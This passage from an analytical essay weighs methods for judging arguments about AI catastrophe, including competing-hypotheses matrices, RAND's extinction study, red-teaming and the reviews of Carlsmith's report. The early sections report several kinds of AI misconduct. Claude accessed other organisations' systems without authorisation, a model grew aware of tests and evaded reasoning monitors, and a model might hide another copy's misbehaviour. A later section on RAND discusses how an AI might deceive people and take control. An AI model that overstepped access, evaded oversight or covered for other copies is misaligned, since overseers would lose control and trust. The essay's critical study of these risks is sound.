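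*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) is less encouraging. Lindsey, whose team studies what happens inside Anthropic's models, wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This slightly favours growth, since more capable systems will meet more situations that their training didn't cover. But if training has narrow effects, any bad habits it produces might be narrow too.

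In November 2026, OpenAI reported in the system card for its new model GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety report that accompanies the model, that it showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, "GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card", November 2026). Both abilities would be useful to a system that will later seek power, but a system that never seeks power might also recognise a test because it is good at noticing when a scenario looks artificial.

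The last row concerns Anthropic's search for further security incidents involving Claude. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. In each case, Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

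The matrix below is the author's own illustration. Its ratings are rough judgments that others could reasonably dispute.

| Evidence | Growth | Local |
|---|---|---|
| Claude got around restrictions on real websites, with minimal impact | 1 | 1 |
| Newer Claude models misbehave less in unfamiliar situations | −1 | 1 |
| Alignment training often works only in narrow contexts | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra shows more awareness of being tested and is sometimes better at evading monitors | 1 | 0 |
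| A search of 481 million transcripts found no further severe cases | 0 | 1 |
| ACH score | −1 | 0 |

ACH ranks the local hypothesis first because of one rating in the second row. The first row has no diagnostic value, so Heuer would remove it in the fourth step. The other three rows are weakly diagnostic but contain no negative ratings, so they don't affect the score.

With the same conversion from ratings to probabilities as before, Bayes' rule also favours the local hypothesis, by 5 to 3. That is too little to change most people's minds. Someone who began with a 20% chance of growth would end at 13%, someone at 50% would end at 38%, and someone at 80% would end at 71%. Most of their disagreement would remain, and it would come from beliefs that aren't in the table.

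Heuer's sixth step is to check how much the result depends on a few critical items. If we change the growth hypothesis's rating in the second row from −1 to 0, the ACH scores are tied at zero. Under Bayes' rule, the five rows then cancel out exactly, so the evidence doesn't change anyone's initial odds.

There is good reason to consider that change, because if models can tell when they are being tested, they are likely to behave well in tests under both hypotheses. The fourth row therefore weakens the second. ACH can't show this, because analysts rate each row separately. The experimental models that Kutasov and colleagues trained can't have known about the specific blackmail scenario, because their initial training finished before Anthropic published it, but a model could still recognise that a scenario is artificial. However, OpenAI's finding concerns a different company's model, so it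 shouldn't cancel the second row altogether.

A similar doubt affects the search for severe incidents. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. A Claude model that wanted to hide misbehaviour might not report it in another copy's transcript. There is no sign that this happened, but as with India's preparations, we shouldn't expect obvious signs if it did. Searches also miss things for more ordinary reasons. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, overlooked a set that included the fourth incident.

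Lindsey's update suggests that some of this evidence will become less useful. He reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As models write out less of their reasoning, a clean transcript becomes weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

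Four of the five rows also come from Anthropic. Its researchers share methods, models and perhaps blind spots, so their findings aren't independent. The second and third rows overlap too, because both partly concern how far the effects of alignment training extend.

The biggest difficulty is that the growth hypothesis has no timeline. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that he thought most current models were "pretty well aligned" but that he remained very worried about future ones. If problems will appear only in much more capable systems, good behaviour today is likely under both hypotheses. That assumption could be true, but it means that most of the evidence we could collect now can't count against the growth hypothesis.

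An analyst could fix part of this by rewording the hypotheses in the fourth step. For example, the growth hypothesis could predict that each new generation of models will seek access its tasks don't require more often than the last did. The local hypothesis could predict that the rate will stay flat or fall. Researchers could then compare generations using records of ordinary work, where models have less reason to suspect a test. The matrix also needs a third column, because failures might grow into something other than power-seeking, such as increasingly serious accidents.

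### RAND's attempt to find an extinction scenario

In 2025, researchers at RAND tried to refute a hypothesis directly instead of comparing it with rivals. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study and worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician, described it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat to humanity, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They counted only the death of every human being as extinction, not the collapse of civilisation, and asked whether AI could cause extinction, leaving aside whether it would try.

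They examined three scenarios:

- *Nuclear war:* they found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. A war using the whole world's arsenal would be catastrophic, but some people would probably survive.
- *Engineered pandemics:* they could not rule out extinction. The main obstacle would be reaching the communities that had isolated themselves.
- *Deliberate warming of the climate:* they concluded that an actor could in principle make the Earth uninhabitable by releasing powerful greenhouse gases, although it was unclear what AI would contribute.

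Vermeer and his colleagues also concluded that AI would have to do four things to succeed in any of these scenarios: aim at extinction, gain control of key physical systems, persuade or deceive people for long enough, and keep running without humans to maintain it. Vermeer thought it plausible that someone could build such a system, perhaps by accident. He thought it would be very hard, but not impossible, for AI to cause extinction.

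The results are less reassuring than a failure to refute the hypothesis suggests. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the full report, which calls the climate scenario "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". So one scenario supported the hypothesis, another was inconclusive, and the third may have refuted it. The hypothesis stood in the third case because AI's role was uncertain, not because the report found that people would survive.

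The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works to inform public debate about such risks, objected in a published reply that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to these three methods, and that people can't reliably predict the plans of something much smarter than they are. It also argued that an AI wouldn't need to kill everyone to take control. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population. The group argued that once an AI had control, it could cause extinction by any method and at any speed.

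The Dutch example understates what conquest required, because the surrender also followed days of fighting and a threat to bomb more cities. The occupation ended when other countries defeated Germany, so the example shows a quick loss of control but not a permanent one. The objection still identifies a gap in RAND's study. In Carlsmith's argument, a permanent loss of human power is an existential catastrophe even if people survive, but the study excluded that outcome from the start. It therefore provides little evidence about his fifth premise, that humanity permanently loses power.

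The objection about other methods is harder to weigh. It is reasonable to doubt that three researchers thought of everything, but one could dismiss any study, however thorough, by appealing to plans that nobody can imagine. The Observatory gave few details of a method that RAND had missed, though it did say that RAND's pandemic scenario relied too heavily on capable robots, since an AI could hire or persuade people to do the physical work.

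RAND's hypothesis, that no scenario of a certain type can be described, suits Popper's method because a single example would refute it, just as one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. But it is hard to decide what counts as an example. Researchers can't observe a future scenario, so they have to judge whether its description is convincing, and RAND required the threat to be conclusive. Few descriptions of technology that doesn't exist yet could meet that standard, even if the danger were real.

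How much we learn from an unsuccessful search depends on how likely it was to succeed if there was something to find. Suppose we start with a 50% chance that a scenario of the kind RAND sought exists. If the team had a 90% chance of finding and recognising it, finding nothing would lower our estimate to 9%. If the team had only a 20% chance, our estimate would fall to 44%. We can't work out the team's actual chance from the study, but it examined only three scenarios and demanded conclusiveness, which suggests the chance was low. This reasoning is stronger for methods that depend on future inventions than for nuclear war, where researchers already know the size of the arsenals and a good deal about the weapons' effects.

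Vermeer also argues against shutting down AI development, because people care a great deal about its benefits and shouldn't give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. But he supports AI safety research, fewer nuclear weapons and better pandemic monitoring. The case against a shutdown depends on how large the benefits are and how probable the catastrophe is. RAND's study measured neither, and Vermeer and his colleagues doubted that probability estimates were much use to policymakers.

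## What experiments found about the competing-hypotheses matrix

The scoring rule has theoretical faults, but analysts might still judge better with a matrix than without one. They might ignore the rule, or gain enough from laying out the evidence to make up for its faults. The most informative test is the trial that Mandel and colleagues ran with 50 British intelligence analysts, whose probabilities they published in 2018. In *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) then examined what the same analysts had written down while they worked.

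### The trial with British analysts

Most of the analysts were new to the job. On average, they were 28 years old and had worked as analysts for 14 months. The researchers randomly assigned 25 of them to take a half-day class in ACH and then use it on the tribe problem. The other 25 could tackle the problem however they liked and took the class afterwards. Everyone worked alone, with pen and paper.

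The detained man was a random member of the region's population, which is made up of four tribes: 5% Acanda, 20% Bango, 30% Conda and 45% Dengo. A truth serum ensured that his answers were accurate. He said, for example, that he was under 40, like 90% of the Conda and Dengo but 10% of the other two tribes. He also spoke Zimban, like 75% of the Acanda and Conda and 25% of the others. If we treat the twelve clues as independent, Bayes' rule gives a 46% chance that he is Conda, 31% Dengo, 15% Bango and 8% Acanda.

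| Measure | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error (0 is perfect) | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 1) | 1.77 | 1.54 |
| Correlation between the analyst's ranking of the tribes and the correct one | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Correlation between rated and true usefulness of the clues | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |

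The analysts who used ACH made larger errors on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 2 percentage points smaller with ACH to 11 points larger. The trial doesn't establish that ACH makes analysts less accurate, although Mandel and colleagues come close to saying so. It is evidence against a large benefit on this kind of problem, since the favourable end of the interval is an improvement of only 2 points.

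Both groups did badly. Ignoring all twelve clues and giving each tribe a 25% chance would have produced an average error of about 0.13, and copying the population shares would have reduced that to about 0.10. Much of the analysts' error came from giving four probabilities that added up to far more than 100%. When the researchers rescaled each analyst's answers to total 100%, the gap between the groups nearly disappeared. Mandel and colleagues also point out that the answers contained very little information about which tribes were more likely, which made any difference between the groups harder to detect.

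### Why better ratings did not lead to better conclusions

ACH did help in one way, by making analysts much better at telling valuable clues from nearly worthless ones. The researchers asked everyone to rate how useful each clue was, and compared the ratings with how much the clue improves the chance of naming the right tribe. With no clues, the best guess is Dengo, which is right 45% of the time. Learning whether a man is under 40 raises that to 58.5%, because you can guess Dengo if he is and Bango if he isn't. Learning whether he has a job raises it only to 45.5%.

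An analyst also has to decide which tribe each clue favours and by how much, combine twelve such judgments, and account for how common each tribe was to begin with. ACH has no step for population shares, and only three of the 25 analysts who used it took them into account. On the clues alone, the man would most likely be Acanda, at 36%, with Conda second at 33%. But the Acanda are so few that the correct probability for them is 8%. An analyst who ignored population shares could therefore rate and combine every clue correctly and still name the wrong tribe.

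The rating scale loses information too. The man has a job, which is true of 25% of the Acanda and Bango and 10% of the Conda and Dengo. This clue favours the Acanda and Bango by 2.5 to 1, but an analyst could reasonably mark it as inconsistent with all four tribes and then remove it for failing to distinguish them. His lack of high social status favours the same two tribes by the same amount, so together the two clues favour them by more than 6 to 1.

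Mandel and colleagues suggest another explanation, which they call speculative. ACH users work along the rows, so they think hard about each piece of evidence but less about each hypothesis, which they judge with a simple tally. In the group without ACH, analysts who rated the clues well also tended to give more accurate probabilities (a correlation of −0.42 between good ratings and error). In the ACH group, the correlation was close to zero, at −0.10. The researchers had not predicted this and want it replicated. Their caution is justified because, with 25 people in each group, chance would produce a difference between the correlations at least this large about a quarter of the time.

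### How the analysts used the technique

Judging by the written notes, the trial may not have tested ACH at all. Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed the rule of counting just the evidence against each hypothesis, while 19 also counted the evidence for it. Only one applied the rating scale the same way to every clue, and nine reached a final conclusion that didn't match their own revised matrix.

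Stricter use of ACH probably would not have improved the results, since the analysts who broke Heuer's rule were keeping relevant evidence that the rule discards. Analysts are also unlikely to be stricter in their everyday work. The analysts in the experiment had just taken the class, had written instructions and knew that researchers would read their work. Dhami and colleagues note that the British military's own handbook departs from Heuer's rule by telling analysts to score how likely each item of evidence would be under each hypothesis and add up all the scores.

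The comparison group is a better reason for caution. The researchers asked its 25 analysts to consider how likely every hypothesis was, say which clues were most diagnostic and explain why they had rejected the alternatives. Sixteen drew a matrix without being told to. The trial therefore compared ACH with a lighter structure, and an analyst who normally writes down the first answer that comes to mind might gain more from ACH. The result is still awkward for an agency, because a few sentences of instructions did about as well as a half-day class.

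Fifteen of the 25 trained analysts tested whether their conclusion would hold if their assumptions changed, compared with one of the untrained analysts. All the evidence in the tribe problem was true, so this check had little chance to help. It may matter more on a real problem, where some of the evidence could be false.

### Whether ACH reduces confirmation bias

Heuer worried mainly about confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Accuracy on the tribe problem measures this bias indirectly, since participants had no reason to want the man to be Conda. Other researchers have tested for it more directly.

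*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004), a technical report from the research organisation MITRE, describes an early experiment on ACH. The team published a journal article under the same title in 2008, with Paul Lehner as first author. As Dhami and colleagues describe that version, participants received evidence in stages, with early evidence favouring one hypothesis and later evidence supporting another. ACH reduced confirmation bias among people with no experience of analysis but not among experienced analysts, partly because the latter showed less bias to start with. It did not make people more willing to switch hypotheses. Only 24 people took part, across four conditions, so all of these results could easily be due to chance.

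Martha Whitesmith published an experiment in 2019 that used an intelligence scenario. She found that analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) did not reduce confirmation bias or serial-position effects, in which people weigh evidence differently depending on when they see it.

Maegherman and colleagues (2020), in *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, gave 191 law students a case in which a suspect looked guilty and let them choose what to find out next. Some had learned ACH, and the others had only read about cognitive bias. Both groups preferred questions that might clear the suspect and rated the exonerating evidence as more important, so there was no bias for ACH to correct. The students who had learned ACH also don't seem to have applied it properly, and only about a third of them said they had used the matrix.

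Confirmation bias was uncommon among Dutch military analysts and officer cadets too. Researchers gave 62 of them tables of evidence that supported different answers depending on how it was weighed. About 66% considered evidence both for and against each hypothesis, 19% relied only on supporting evidence, the habit Heuer wanted to break, and 15% relied only on evidence against, as his rule requires. When the credibility of some items changed, 98% of those who weighed both sides changed their answer to match, compared with a third of those who looked only at evidence against, though that third is only about three people, too few for the exact figure to mean much.

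The layout of the matrix may even work against its purpose. In a related experiment with 161 students and staff at a British university, one group saw the hypotheses in columns, as Heuer recommended, another saw them in rows, and a third read a paragraph about each hypothesis. Most people in the row group avoided relying on supporting evidence alone, while most in the other two groups chose the answer that such reliance would produce. One possible reason is that people read across, so a row lets them take in everything about one hypothesis before moving to the next. The experiment used a single task, and no participant followed the whole ACH procedure.

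### Uncertain and overlapping evidence

Real analysts rarely get exact percentages, so Karvetski and Mandel (2020) used a more realistic task in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*. They asked 227 Canadian graduates, recruited online from the public, to judge whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. Each of the six cases had three pieces of evidence: a background check that called one answer "likely" or "highly likely", and claims from two informants with NATO reliability codes. The codes in the experiment ranged from a completely reliable source with completely credible information to a source whose reliability couldn't be judged, with information that was "possibly true".

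These cases had no correct answer, so the researchers measured consistency. Before seeing any cases, participants said what probability they attached to each phrase and code. On average they took "likely" to mean 68%, and gave the best informants an 83% chance of being right and the worst 44%. The researchers could then use Bayes' rule to calculate what each participant should conclude from their own probabilities.

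People fell well short of that standard with or without ACH. In one case, the background check and a poor informant suggested that a person was a street artist, while an excellent informant said the person was a gang member. On average, participants' own figures implied a 71% chance of a gang member, but the probability they gave was only 58% when the researchers rescaled their two answers to total 100%. Participants were similarly too cautious across the cases. ACH didn't reduce this caution or make the two probabilities add up to 100%.

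The six cases included three mirror-image pairs, identical except that the two answers had swapped places. A consistent person would swap the two probabilities as well. Participants were off by an average of 22 percentage points with ACH and 18 without it. Supporters value ACH for making analysts more consistent, but participants were slightly less consistent with it. The difference fell just short of statistical significance.

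The most worrying result is that ACH users gave weight to worthless evidence. If an informant is as likely to be wrong as right, his claim should count equally for both hypotheses, but ACH users rated it as favouring whatever he had said and gave it about 30% of the weight they gave to perfectly reliable evidence. Karvetski and Mandel point out that three such informants could cancel out one excellent source who says the opposite. They didn't collect these ratings from the comparison group, so people without ACH may make the same mistake.

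ACH also seems to handle overlapping evidence badly. Karvetski and Mandel summarise another 2020 experiment, which they ran with Irwin, that included two perfectly correlated clues, so the second added nothing to the first. ACH users tended to count both in full, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. Participants judged the probabilities before and after using ACH, and their answers were less coherent afterwards. They were no more accurate than a comparison group.

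### The case for ACH

Other researchers have judged ACH more favourably. In January 2000 Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, compared ACH with less formal approaches and found it had significant advantages, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006). For his doctoral dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, Stephen Coulthart reviewed a random sample of more than 2,000 studies and found moderate to strong evidence for three of twelve core techniques: ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. In a 2017 article based on similar work, he wrote that ACH had "a highly credible evidence base".

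Mandel and colleagues call that conclusion unwarranted, because the few experiments on ACH had small samples, often lacked a suitable comparison group and almost never measured accuracy. They seem right about ACH as a whole. Few direct tests of ACH existed, so they can have made up only a small part of so large a pool of studies. Coulthart also wrote before the trial with British analysts.

Coulthart's more detailed findings are easier to reconcile with the later experiments. He concluded that weighting evidence seemed to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis, and his own experiment with 21 graduate students suggested the same. These findings support the part of ACH that helped the British analysts, who became better at judging which clues were useful, but they don't support a scoring rule that counts only evidence against a hypothesis.

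Defenders also say that accuracy is the wrong test, because ACH is meant to make reasoning visible. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* recommends it for controversial issues where analysts want to leave an "audit trail" of what they considered. This is useful if the trail is accurate, but nine of the 25 British analysts gave a conclusion that their matrix didn't support, and a reviewer who relied on the matrix would have misunderstood how they reached it. Extra prompts might help. Dhami and colleagues describe an experiment with 20 students in which a version of ACH that also asked for premises and critical questions made assumptions more explicit and reasoning easier to repeat than ordinary ACH did. It is unclear whether it made the students more accurate.

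There is less evidence on teamwork. Heuer thought a shared matrix would help colleagues find exactly where they disagreed and argue about it less personally. That is plausible, but the British trial didn't test it because everyone worked alone. In 2008, Convertino and colleagues tried a collaborative version with nine groups of three students. All the groups showed confirmation bias, and it was stronger in groups whose members began with similar beliefs. Every group used ACH, so the study doesn't show whether they would have done worse without it.

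Nearly all these studies had small samples, which weakens the favourable results as much as the unfavourable ones. Whitesmith adds that a study with fewer than 50 participants can still have enough statistical power if the effect is large. If ACH improved judgment as much as its official promoters suggest, a trial with 50 analysts should have had a reasonable chance of detecting the improvement, but it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

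The remaining objection is that the tribe problem supplied every likelihood and every hypothesis. Mandel and colleagues reply that real problems are harder, and they see no reason why a technique that fails on an easy problem should succeed on a hard one. This is only partly convincing, because ACH might help most when there is too much evidence to remember, just as a shopping list is more useful for forty items than for three. The CIA primer makes this claim but cites no evidence for it. The reply works better against the complaint about exact numbers, because the graffiti experiment replaced them with vague phrases and ACH still didn't help.

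Three of the unfavourable results are not fully independent, because David Mandel co-authored the British trial, the graffiti experiment and the experiment with overlapping clues. Whitesmith and Maegherman's team worked separately from him and also found no benefit, so the results are less likely to depend on one researcher's choice of tasks.

### Overcorrection and random error

Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, David Mandel and Philip Tetlock made a broader criticism in *Restructuring structured analytic techniques in intelligence* (2018), arguing that most biases have an opposite. People can be overconfident or underconfident, and can cling to a belief or abandon it too readily. A technique that pushes everyone in one direction will help some people but harm those who already lean too far that way. For example, training in humility would have harmed the forecasters whom Mandel and Barnes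 found to be underconfident.

ACH pushes people away from supporting evidence, which could be a useful correction for someone who sees only support. But the two-thirds of Dutch analysts who already weighed both sides would have to discard half of what they had noticed to follow Heuer's rule. An agency would have to know which way its analysts err before it could tell whether the technique would help. Karvetski and Mandel suspect that it harms the best analysts most and may help the worst, but the experiments described here did not test this.

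Chang and colleagues also criticized agencies for "noise neglect". Agencies worry about bias, which pushes judgments in a particular direction, but overlook noise, the random variation between analysts or in one analyst's work from day to day. Each additional step in a technique requires more judgments, which can add noise.

In an example matrix from Mandel and colleagues, three analysts agree that five items count mildly against hypothesis A and three count more strongly against hypothesis B. The analysts differ only in how strong an inconsistency has to be before they mark it −2 instead of −1.

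| Analyst | Score for A | Score for B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses −2 readily | −5 | −6 | A |
| In between | −5 | −5 | Tie |
| Uses −2 rarely | −5 | −3 | B |

The three analysts hold nearly the same view of the evidence, but the scoring rule gives them three different answers. (The original article has the first and last rankings the wrong way round.)

Software can do the addition, as it did in part of the graffiti experiment, but people still have to choose the ratings. None of the experiments described here had a language model fill in the matrix. A model that applied the same threshold to every cell would remove one source of noise. It would still need starting probabilities, and if it used Heuer's rule, it would discard the supporting evidence.

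### How far the results apply to arguments about AI

None of these participants assessed an argument about AI catastrophe, but some of their mistakes seem likely to recur when people do, because the conditions that produced those mistakes are more severe in that setting.

Most of the British analysts who used analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) left out starting probabilities, even though they had been given the population shares. No such figures exist for AI, so starting probabilities are even easier to leave out there. Yet they accounted for most of the disagreement in the matrix on AI failures.

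Evidence about AI also overlaps and varies in quality. The experiment with correlated clues suggests people using ACH would treat the overlapping rows in the matrix on AI failures as independent evidence. The graffiti experiment suggests they would give some weight to an unverified story about a system resisting shutdown, even if they thought the story was as likely to be false as true.

Participants in the experiments also knew that one of the listed hypotheses was true, whereas a list of possible futures for AI is almost certainly incomplete. There is little evidence that ACH leads people to think of missing possibilities, though it could be valuable if it did, even if its scores were useless. Kretz and colleagues compared it with two other techniques in a study of 27 junior engineers, and those using ACH did not consistently come up with more hypotheses.

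Participants also had no stake in the answer. Many people who write about AI catastrophe have defended a position in public for years, and some have built careers on it. Confirmation bias may be much stronger among them than among law students reading about an invented suspect, which would give ACH more to correct. That possibility is probably the best remaining reason to try ACH on AI arguments. The 2008 experiment by Lehner and colleagues is mildly discouraging, because ACH didn't make people more willing to give up a hypothesis they had only just adopted.

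Finally, each of these tasks had a single question, and every clue was about it. An analyst who filled in a careful matrix for each of Carlsmith's six premises would still have to combine the six answers, which nobody in these experiments had to do.

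## Red teams, devil's advocates and commissioned critics

When analysts list their assumptions or fill in a matrix, they have to find the faults in their own reasoning. An agency can also ask someone else to look for them. The organiser must decide who criticises, what the critics may see and who must answer them, and procedures called "red-teaming" differ on each point.

| Procedure | Who criticises | What the critics see | Who must answer |
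|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocacy | A colleague, on instructions | The draft and its evidence | The draft's authors |
| Competing team | Analysts from outside the original team | The same raw evidence | Often nobody, since the decision-maker just gets two reports |
| Premortem | The planners themselves | Their own plan | The planners, by revising it |
| Structured debate | Two sides with opposing cases | Each other's case | Each side, in front of whoever decides |

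A devil's advocate picks the premises most open to doubt and builds the best case against the conclusion. The authors then rebut that case or revise their argument. A competing team starts again from the evidence and ideally reaches its own conclusion before reading the first team's. In structured debate, which researchers often call dialectical inquiry, one side presents a plan and its assumptions, the other presents a counterplan based on opposite assumptions, and the two sides debate them.

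The psychologist Gary Klein devised the premortem, which he explains in *Performing a Project Premortem*. The team assumes that the project has already failed and asks what went wrong, whereas in an ordinary critique people ask what might go wrong. Team members separately write down reasons for the failure, then pool them and use them to strengthen the plan.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

Many laboratory experiments have compared devil's advocacy and structured debate with an "expert" approach, in which a group receives one recommendation that nobody challenges. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of these experiments found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions. Valacich and Schwenk describe the earlier research as favourable to both techniques in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry*, and Coulthart's review also rated devil's advocacy well.

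An uncriticised recommendation is a weak baseline, though. The techniques also make a group's work more orderly, which could explain some of the benefit even if the disagreement itself has no effect.

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who studies dissent, asked whether a critic has to believe the criticism. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes one of her experiments. Participants considered a compensation case and read arguments that seemed to come from other people but were written in advance by the experimenters. Each participant was told that two others agreed with her that compensation should be low. In some conditions, a fourth person argued for high compensation and was presented either as sincere or as playing devil's advocate on the experimenter's instructions. The fourth person's arguments were identical in both cases.

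In an early experiment, the devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of more support for the view they already held. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then compared a sincere dissenter with three versions of the devil's advocate. Participants knew that the advocate privately agreed with the assigned position in one version, knew that the advocate disagreed in another, and weren't told in the third. The sincere dissenter did better than all three, judged by the quantity and quality of participants' solutions. Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that "you can't argue with the person who's pretending".

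For *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Stefan Schulz-Hardt and his colleagues put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. Groups whose members really disagreed were less inclined to seek information that supported their favourite option, and real disagreement prevented this bias better than devil's advocacy did.

A group can generate more solutions and search with less bias and still reach the wrong answer. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) used a task with a right answer, in which groups of three chose among four job candidates. Each member's own information made the best candidate look worse than the others, so a group could find the right answer only by pooling what its members knew.

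| Starting position | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| Everyone has all the information | 19 of 19 |
| All prefer the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagree, and all are wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagree, and one is right | 26 of 42 (62%) |

The dissenters in the third row's groups were wrong but still seem to have helped. Groups with some disagreement talked for about 70% longer than groups without any, and brought up 71% of the available information instead of 54%. The evidence that wrong dissenters help is weak. If there were no true difference between the second and third rows, chance would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time, and a 1985 experiment by Stasser and Titus found no benefit from disagreement between two wrong camps.

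This task also differs from the argument over AI because every group that had all the information chose the right candidate, so the only difficulty was sharing the facts. Most of the arguments about AI catastrophe have been public for years, and people who have read all of them still disagree. Sincere dissent may help a group notice a neglected consideration, but it can't be expected to resolve disagreement among people who already know the arguments.

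### What premortems change

Collins's *The premortem* summarises the best-known test of the technique, which Veinott and colleagues published in 2010. They had 178 university students assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu epidemic, under five conditions. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed pros and cons, or cons only. They also regained the most confidence after thinking of solutions.

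Neither change shows better judgment, because nobody carried out the plan and there was no correct level of confidence to compare against. In support of the method, Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes, and cited a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. That experiment also didn't test whether people's explanations were correct, only how long they were and what type they were.

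Field studies suggest that premortems are good at producing worries. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run US nuclear facilities, reviewed 39 premortems at the Savannah River Site and credited them with greatly improving project teams' ability to identify risks, though these were practitioners judging their own method. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams, with 68 members in total, through a year-long project. The teams came up with an average of 17.8 distinct reasons why their game might fail and 16.7 ways to prevent failure. They often worried that their game was too complex, but few teams then simplified it.

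The result of a premortem on arguments about AI will depend on which failure people imagine. If a company's staff suppose that their safety plan has led to disaster, they will probably become more worried about AI. If Carlsmith's readers suppose that it is 2070 and nothing terrible has happened, they will probably become less worried. Both groups would have followed the procedure properly. A premortem is useful for finding overlooked reasons, but the drop in confidence that follows is not evidence that confidence was too high. Running the exercise in both directions would at least avoid favoring one conclusion from the start.

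### Team B

The most famous competing team looked at the Soviet Union. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued that American intelligence had repeatedly underestimated how many missiles the Soviets would deploy. The president's board of outside intelligence advisers pressed for a competing assessment, and in 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, agreed. Three panels of outsiders received the same secret evidence as the government's analysts. Two studied air defence and missile accuracy. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet strategic aims and is the one people usually mean by "Team B".

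Pipes's panel concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking military superiority and preparing to fight and win a nuclear war. It accused the CIA of assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans, and of counting weapons while neglecting Soviet writing on strategy. This criticism of the CIA's method was reasonable, and some historians still credit the panel for it.

The panel's specific judgments were poor. It expected the Soviets to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had about 235. It also considered whether the Soviets had found a way to track submarines without relying on sound. There was no evidence that they had deployed such a system, but the panel suggested that they might have done so secretly. Heuer warned against dropping a hypothesis just because nothing supports it yet, but a lack of evidence is also what one would expect if no such system existed.

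Team B was trying to correct an underestimate from the 1960s, but by 1976 the official estimates were overstating Soviet weapons growth. In 1983 the CIA concluded that Soviet spending on new weapons had hardly grown since 1976, and a 1989 internal review found that the agency's estimates from 1974 to 1986 had overstated how fast Soviet strategic forces would improve.

The choice of critics made this outcome likely. The panel acknowledged in its own report that the organisers had picked people known to take a darker view of the Soviet threat than the official consensus. A Senate committee objected in 1978 that the panel represented only one segment of opinion. Its members were sincere, as were the more effective critics in Nemeth's experiments, but nobody commissioned a Team C to argue that the CIA was too alarmed. The two sides were also badly matched in debate, which one CIA official compared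 to a high school football team playing the Washington Redskins. Team B had seasoned officials such as Paul Nitze, while the CIA sent much younger analysts.

The official estimate for 1976 was grimmer than its predecessors, although those involved disagreed about how much Team B contributed to the change. The case shows that critics can be wrong even when they have secret evidence, expertise, conviction and a receptive audience, but one case can't show how competing teams usually perform.

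### The reviews of Carlsmith's report

Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, commissioned reviews of *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* from people with much more varied opinions than Team B's. The reviewers saw the whole argument, most of them gave a probability for each premise, and Carlsmith replied to some of their comments. But Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers, so the range of their answers is weak evidence of how common each view is among experts.

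The twelve reviewers' overall estimates were 0.00002%, less than 0.001%, 0.4%, 0.5%, 2%, 2%, 3.5%, 9%, 12%, 30%, 65% and more than 77%. The median is a little under 3%, not far from Carlsmith's 5%, but the highest is nearly four million times the lowest. The table shows how four of the reviewers compare with Carlsmith.

| Premise | Carlsmith | David Thorstad | David Wallace | Anonymous reviewer | Daniel Kokotajlo |
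|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Powerful planning systems are feasible | 65% | 75% | 10% | 90% | 77% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 20% | 80% | 50% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build | 40% | 0.1% | 30% | 80% | 75% |
| 4. Power-seeking causes $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 95% | 10% | 90% |
| 5. Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 0.5% | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | None given | 70% | 98% |
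| Overall | 5% | 0.00002% | 2% | 2% | 65% |

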